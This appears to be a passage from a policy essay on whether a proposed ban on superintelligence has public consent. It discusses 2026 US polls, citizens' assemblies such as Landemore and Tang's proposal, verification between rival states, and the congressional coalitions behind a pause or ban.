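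The Statement on Superintelligence goes beyond the alignment-first view by requiring public agreement before anyone lifts its proposed ban. Even if every scientist thought superintelligence was safe, people could refuse it because they wanted to keep their jobs or govern themselves. They would not have to share a value target or defend their reasons to experts. This gives the Statement a better claim to pluralism than a ban that could be lifted on technical grounds alone. But the requirement is lopsided, because nobody has to ask the public before imposing the ban.

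### What pollsters have asked

The organisers may have thought that the public already agreed. They published polling in which 64% supported the Statement's position and 5% preferred the status quo, as Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. A campaign's own poll deserves some caution, but independent pollsters have since found majorities that lean the same way. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compares five national polls from 2026, all of them American:

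| Poll | Sample | What the pollster asked | Answer | Democrats / Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI in the US moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% too quickly | 64% / 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What should US companies do about the speed of AI research and development? | 12% stop, 43% slow down | 68% / 41% |
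| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Should US companies stop or slow down powerful AI "until their safety can be evaluated", keep going or move faster? | 30% stop, 47% slow down | Not published |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | 64% too fast | 76% / 54% |
| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% too quickly | 82% / 59% |

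The size of the majority depends heavily on the question. Quinnipiac found 77% in favour of stopping or slowing down, about a week after CBS found 55%. Sampling error might explain a gap of about four points, but not 22. Unlike CBS's question, Quinnipiac's gave a reason for stopping and a point at which work could resume. OpenAI also announced a pause in training around the time of the Quinnipiac poll, which may have changed some minds.

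Consent to a policy, like consent to an operation, requires that people know what will be done, have heard the main risks and are free to refuse. Somebody who tells a pollster that AI is advancing too quickly has not agreed to 20-year prison sentences for illegal training, delayed cures for disease or airstrikes on foreign data centres. Frazier (2026) similarly argues in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only broad indications of how people would judge a particular proposal.

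In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin cites a finding that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if this slows development. This is closer to consent because it mentions a tradeoff. It supports pacing, but leaves open how much delay people would accept, or whether they would accept a ban.

Polls are better evidence against public consent than for it. Only 19% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted companies to keep their current pace or speed up, and even in the CBS poll only 44% did. AI companies therefore can't claim that the American public has asked them to race. The polls didn't cover the other 96% of humanity, though, and the Statement does not specify which public has to buy in.

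Americans also disagree about who should act. In Lazar's terms, they approve of the purpose of regulation but doubt the people who would hold the power. Rose (2026) reports in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that nearly eight in ten think it urgent for the government to pursue AI regulation. But in one survey, people trusted independent experts with the job more than either the federal government or the industry.

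### Whether building also needs consent

Dean Ball has objected to restraint on behalf of the people it would restrain. According to Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, Ball argues that a pause by the United States alone would have "unconscionable consequences for the rights and liberties of American citizens". The objection has some force. The government would have to watch what people do with powerful chips, and under a regime like MIRI's it would also restrict what researchers may publish. (Ball himself called for an end to the AI race in September 2026, so he evidently does not think that liberty rules out every kind of restraint.)

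The Statement's supporters are not committed to a pause by one country alone, but that only partly answers him. If other countries joined, America would have less need to stop chips and researchers from moving abroad, but many more people would live under the restrictions, including people whose governments never asked for their consent.

A stronger reply is that the companies lack permission too. The organisers quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* complain that companies are pursuing a potentially dangerous technology without "broad public consent". Sharma and Monalisa, two researchers writing in The Indian Express, ask why firms that gain from moving first should also decide which risks everyone else must accept. They point out that citizens can vote out a government but can hardly see inside an AI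 company. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Humanity's Flight 93 Moment* (2026) compares Americans to the passengers on a hijacked plane in 2001, who voted before they tried to retake it, and urges American voters and their representatives to take control from the companies. On that analogy, people in other countries are passengers too, but they have no representation in Congress.

Imposing a risk does not always require consent. Nobody asks strangers for permission to drive, although roughly 40,000 Americans die on the roads each year, or about one in 8,500. Most people accept this risk because they benefit from roads, elected governments make the traffic laws, and injured people can sue. If superintelligence had even a 1% chance of killing everyone, each person would face about 85 times the yearly risk of death on American roads. Nobody could sue after such a catastrophe, and people in most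 countries would have had no part in making the rules.

So the companies need some kind of public authority to build superintelligence, but that doesn't mean every person on Earth should have a veto. If everyone did, someone with a fatal disease that superintelligence might cure could reasonably claim a veto over the ban. One could answer that developers impose a danger on others while a ban only stops the developers, but a ban that extends to universities and foreign countries also imposes something on people.

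Gabriel suggests imagining that people don't know their own place in the world, which helps a little. For all they knew, they could be dying or a healthy 20-year-old, so they would have to consider both, as Bostrom's average does. They could also live in California or Chad, so they would have good reason to reject any arrangement in which only Californians, or only Americans, decide.

Until somebody sets up a fairer arrangement, development either continues or stops. A short pause is easier to undo than a failed launch, which is a reason to pause while the public decides. This is a much weaker reason to keep a ban for decades, because many of the people then living under it would have had no part in approving it.

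### A witness that rivals could believe

A citizens' assembly is one way for the public to consider a question more carefully than a poll allows. Organisers usually pick ordinary people at random, who then hear from experts, discuss the question at length and make recommendations. Ireland's parliament convened one on abortion, an issue politicians had avoided for years. Scientific American's *Citizens' Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy* describes how 99 randomly selected members, who matched the population in age, gender and geography, met over several months in 2016 and 2017. A significant majority recommended legalising abortion with limits on how late in pregnancy it could take place, and a referendum followed in 2018.

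In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) think an assembly could help with a problem that the AI companies cannot solve by agreeing among themselves. The companies are racing one another within a larger race between the United States and China. American companies and officials use the race with China as their main argument against binding rules, and they would lose that excuse if the race ended.

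Landemore and Tang regard both races as stag hunts, in which each side would slow down if it trusted the others to do the same. They conclude that no single world power has to control frontier AI. The rivals need a way to verify what the others are doing and a witness they all believe. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could do some of the verifying. But if the companies bring in the evaluators and set the risk thresholds themselves, a rival government has little reason to believe the results. Landemore and Tang therefore want an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments.

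Independence could matter a lot. Suppose a country thinks it 60% likely that its rival has slowed down. Inspectors would catch a rival that was still racing 80% of the time, and they never raise a false alarm. If they report that all is well, the country's confidence rises to

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 88%.

In the earlier example of a stag hunt, a country had to be 84% sure of its rival before it was worth waiting, so this report would be enough. Now suppose the country also sees a one in four chance that the inspectors are working for the rival and would report that all is well whatever they found. The chance of catching a cheat drops to 60%, and the same report raises confidence only to

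0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) ≈ 79%,

which is not enough.

Ordinary citizens, however, can't inspect a data centre or read a model's training code. They would help only if they appointed or at least oversaw the inspectors, and if both governments trusted them to do so honestly. Beijing might not trust them, especially since one of the plan's two authors represents Taiwan.

### Choosing the members

Landemore, Sorota and Tang had already argued for random selection in AI governance in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023). A random draw of 100 people from the world's population would include, on average, about 18 Indians, 17 Chinese and four Americans. Such an assembly would be far more representative than MacAskill's international project, in which the United States would hold 52% of the shares, but it would also be harder to persuade the US government to support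 it.

Choosing members by lottery would not guarantee their independence from governments. An authoritarian state could choose which of its citizens were available, coach them or threaten their families. Organisers could let members vote in secret, but members would still have to speak openly to persuade anyone.

A small assembly could also misrepresent the public by chance. If 55% of humanity would favour a pause after proper discussion, an assembly of 99 would still have about a 16% chance of a majority against it. With 999 members, the chance would be below one in a thousand. A close vote in a small assembly should therefore be treated as weak evidence of what the public would favour.

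In an essay from August, Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, sets out how to reach a global assembly in stages, in case there is no time for the whole process:

1. AI models would ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI, and combine the answers into a draft constitution for it within months.
2. People from around the world would discuss and revise the draft online, with AI facilitators.
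3. Local and national assemblies, ideally with referendums, would send their results to a global assembly, which could ratify, amend or replace the earlier drafts.

Some of this has worked on a small scale. In 2022 Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in small online groups to discuss harassment in virtual reality. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, trained a model on principles from about 1,000 Americans, and it gave less biased answers in some areas than the standard model. Both exercises were about how a product should behave. Neither company asked people whether it should stop building something, and companies have much less reason to ask that.

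### Who sets the agenda

The difference between the CBS and Quinnipiac results suggests that whoever wrote the assembly's questions would have a lot of influence. "How fast should AI advance?" presupposes that it should. Landemore's questions leave more room for refusal. She would ask people what they want AI to do for them, "if anything", what it should never be allowed to do and who should govern it.

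But her quickest stage would run on the AI companies' own products, because only they can reach about a billion people each. The companies have an interest in the answers, and their models would summarise them. Landemore acknowledges the danger, citing an Economist investigation which found that 25 leading models often had more extreme values than the average person in 88 countries, and in some cases were more secular or individualist than any society. She would have several models debate the draft and record their disagreements, then have people correct it. That would help, although a handful of companies would still control all the models.

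Landemore would ask the United Nations to convene the final assembly. This would give the companies less influence but governments more, since the UN answers to its member states. An assembly that chose its own agenda, experts and inspectors would be more independent of both, though it would still need a funder.

### When the experts disagree

Ordinary people have dealt with divided experts before. In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists splice genes from one species into another. Leading scientists argued publicly on both sides, so the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, set up a review board of residents, including a nurse, a nun and an engineer. According to Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026), the board held hearings for months, then allowed the research with safeguards similar to those scientists had recommended at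 a 1975 conference. Biotechnology companies later settled in the city, partly because the rules were clear.

This example is encouraging, but the board had an easier task than an assembly on superintelligence would. It was deciding about laboratories in one city, and later boards could tighten the rules if something went wrong. The assembly would have to judge a system that might be impossible to correct.

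*What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, a forum essay, suggests that assemblies are well suited to deciding how much risk a society should bear and for what purpose. Specialists should diagnose technical failures, which takes expertise and speed. Officials should handle emergencies within limits an assembly has set beforehand, and an assembly should later review whether they acted properly.

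This works better when the specialists roughly agree. Suppose an assembly allows companies to train a new model only if the risk of catastrophe is below 1%, and five specialists put that risk at 0.1%, 0.5%, 0.8%, 5% and 20%. Training would be allowed if the assembly went by the median estimate, 0.8%, but not if it went by the mean, about 5.3%. The choice between them depends on how cautious people want to be, so the assembly would have to decide in advance how to combine conflicting estimates as well as how much risk to allow.

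### Who would obey it

Landemore does not expect any court to enforce the result. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners invoke even though many signatories violate it daily. Countries that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or preferential supplies of chips. But only governments can withhold chips, and liberal democracies control most of the supply chain. The threat might influence a small country, and perhaps China, but it would have little effect on the United States.

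Existing assemblies also depend on politicians. Belgium has gone further with assemblies than most countries. In Brussels, 45 citizens and 15 members of parliament propose policies together, and the German-speaking region has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019. But Internazionale's *Prove pratiche di democrazia* (2026) notes that assemblies rely on political institutions for money and standing, and that elected politicians usually decide whether to adopt their proposals. Ireland's assembly led to a change in the law because parliament had asked for its advice and voters had the final say, but there is no world parliament or global referendum.

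According to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), the American and Chinese governments both responded coldly to Amodei's September essay, another discouraging sign. Both would find it harder to accuse a random group of citizens of protecting a business or helping a rival, but they could ignore that group with few consequences. Developers could also move to a lenient jurisdiction, and *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) lists this freedom among the obstacles to public control.

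A global assembly would probably also come too late to authorise the first pause, though it might help decide how a long one should end. The Universal Declaration gained its influence over decades, whereas Wiblin points to growing evidence that AI research could be fully automated as soon as 2027.

A company could commit itself to a smaller assembly much sooner. *Earning a social license for transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of randomly selected citizens to consider the documents that govern how AI models behave. According to an article on the site Democracy Without Borders, Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas had earlier suggested adding a worldwide citizens' assembly to OpenAI's board or replacing the board's appointed members with one. Such an assembly could have legal power over one company but could not stop a rival.

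### Different reasons for the same ban

An elected legislature can restrain companies in its own country. After the November elections, Sanders asked the new Democratic majority for a moratorium on data centres, a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to make the pause and the ban its top priority, according to Common Dreams. Wiblin names the Republican senators Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn as leaders in the push for action on AI. If every Democrat agreed, four Republican votes in the Senate would overcome a filibuster. To override a veto, supporters would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republicans in the House, by Wiblin's count of the seats.

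Leicht, who works on international AI policy, doubts that such a coalition would produce a good law. He was responding to a bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to halt data centre construction. The bill's sympathisers worry about jobs, the environment, concentrated wealth and extinction, and nearly all of these causes have larger constituencies than extinction does. When the negotiators have to compromise, Leicht expects them to drop what safety advocates care about most. The resulting law might limit the release of models but not their development inside companies, or it might impose an American pause with a vague promise to negotiate a treaty later. He thinks a pause without a treaty would be worse than no pause, because development would eventually resume outside democratic control.

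Suppose, for example, that a legislature has three equal groups. One fears unemployment, another fears rule by a few companies, and the third fears extinction, and each thinks the other two dangers are exaggerated. All three vote for a ban in principle. If they then vote on each clause separately, the limit on internal development loses by two to one, because only the group that fears extinction wants it. The clauses on jobs and corporate power lose in the same way. Real legislators avoid this by trading votes, but then the groups with the most votes to trade get the most of what they want.

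The Sanders–Casar bill is some evidence against Leicht's prediction, because it keeps the main safety demands. It would restrict training itself and ban superintelligence. Leicht also argued that radical proposals for a pause had no moderate counterpart that might benefit from them. But MINT Research's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026) reports that members of both parties introduced narrower bills after the July attack on Hugging Face. The Frontier Act would let the government suspend the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. None of these bills has become law, so nobody knows which provisions would survive negotiation.

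Whether this coalition counts as pluralist depends partly on what holds it together. The philosopher John Rawls used the term "overlapping consensus" for agreement on a principle among people with different moral views, who each support it for their own moral reasons. He contrasted this with a truce that lasts only while it suits both sides. The signatories of the Statement seem close to an overlapping consensus, since Bannon and a Nobel laureate could each defend the same sentence from their own beliefs. A coalition that passes a bill by trading clauses is closer to a truce, and may split once one group gets what it wanted.

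Pluralism also concerns the people who disagree with the coalition. A majority with many different reasons for a ban can still ignore a patient who hopes for a cure or a researcher whose work poses little danger. A pluralist law would try to accommodate them. It could keep existing models legal, exempt medical systems below a set level of general capability, and expire unless legislators voted to renew it. With an expiry date, supporters would also have to reconsider periodically whether they still agreed.

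A law that Congress passed in a panic might do none of this. Wiblin expects that it would take another shocking incident to win over Trump or enough Republicans to override him, and that the slogan would then be "ban superintelligence". The public might be so angry that politicians would see interfering with AI companies as good in itself. Wiblin wants people to draft careful legislation beforehand. He also wants Congress to question company staff under oath about which models they are training, how much computing power they are using and whether they have left embarrassing safety tests unpublished. Voters would need answers like these to give informed consent to either a ban or further training.
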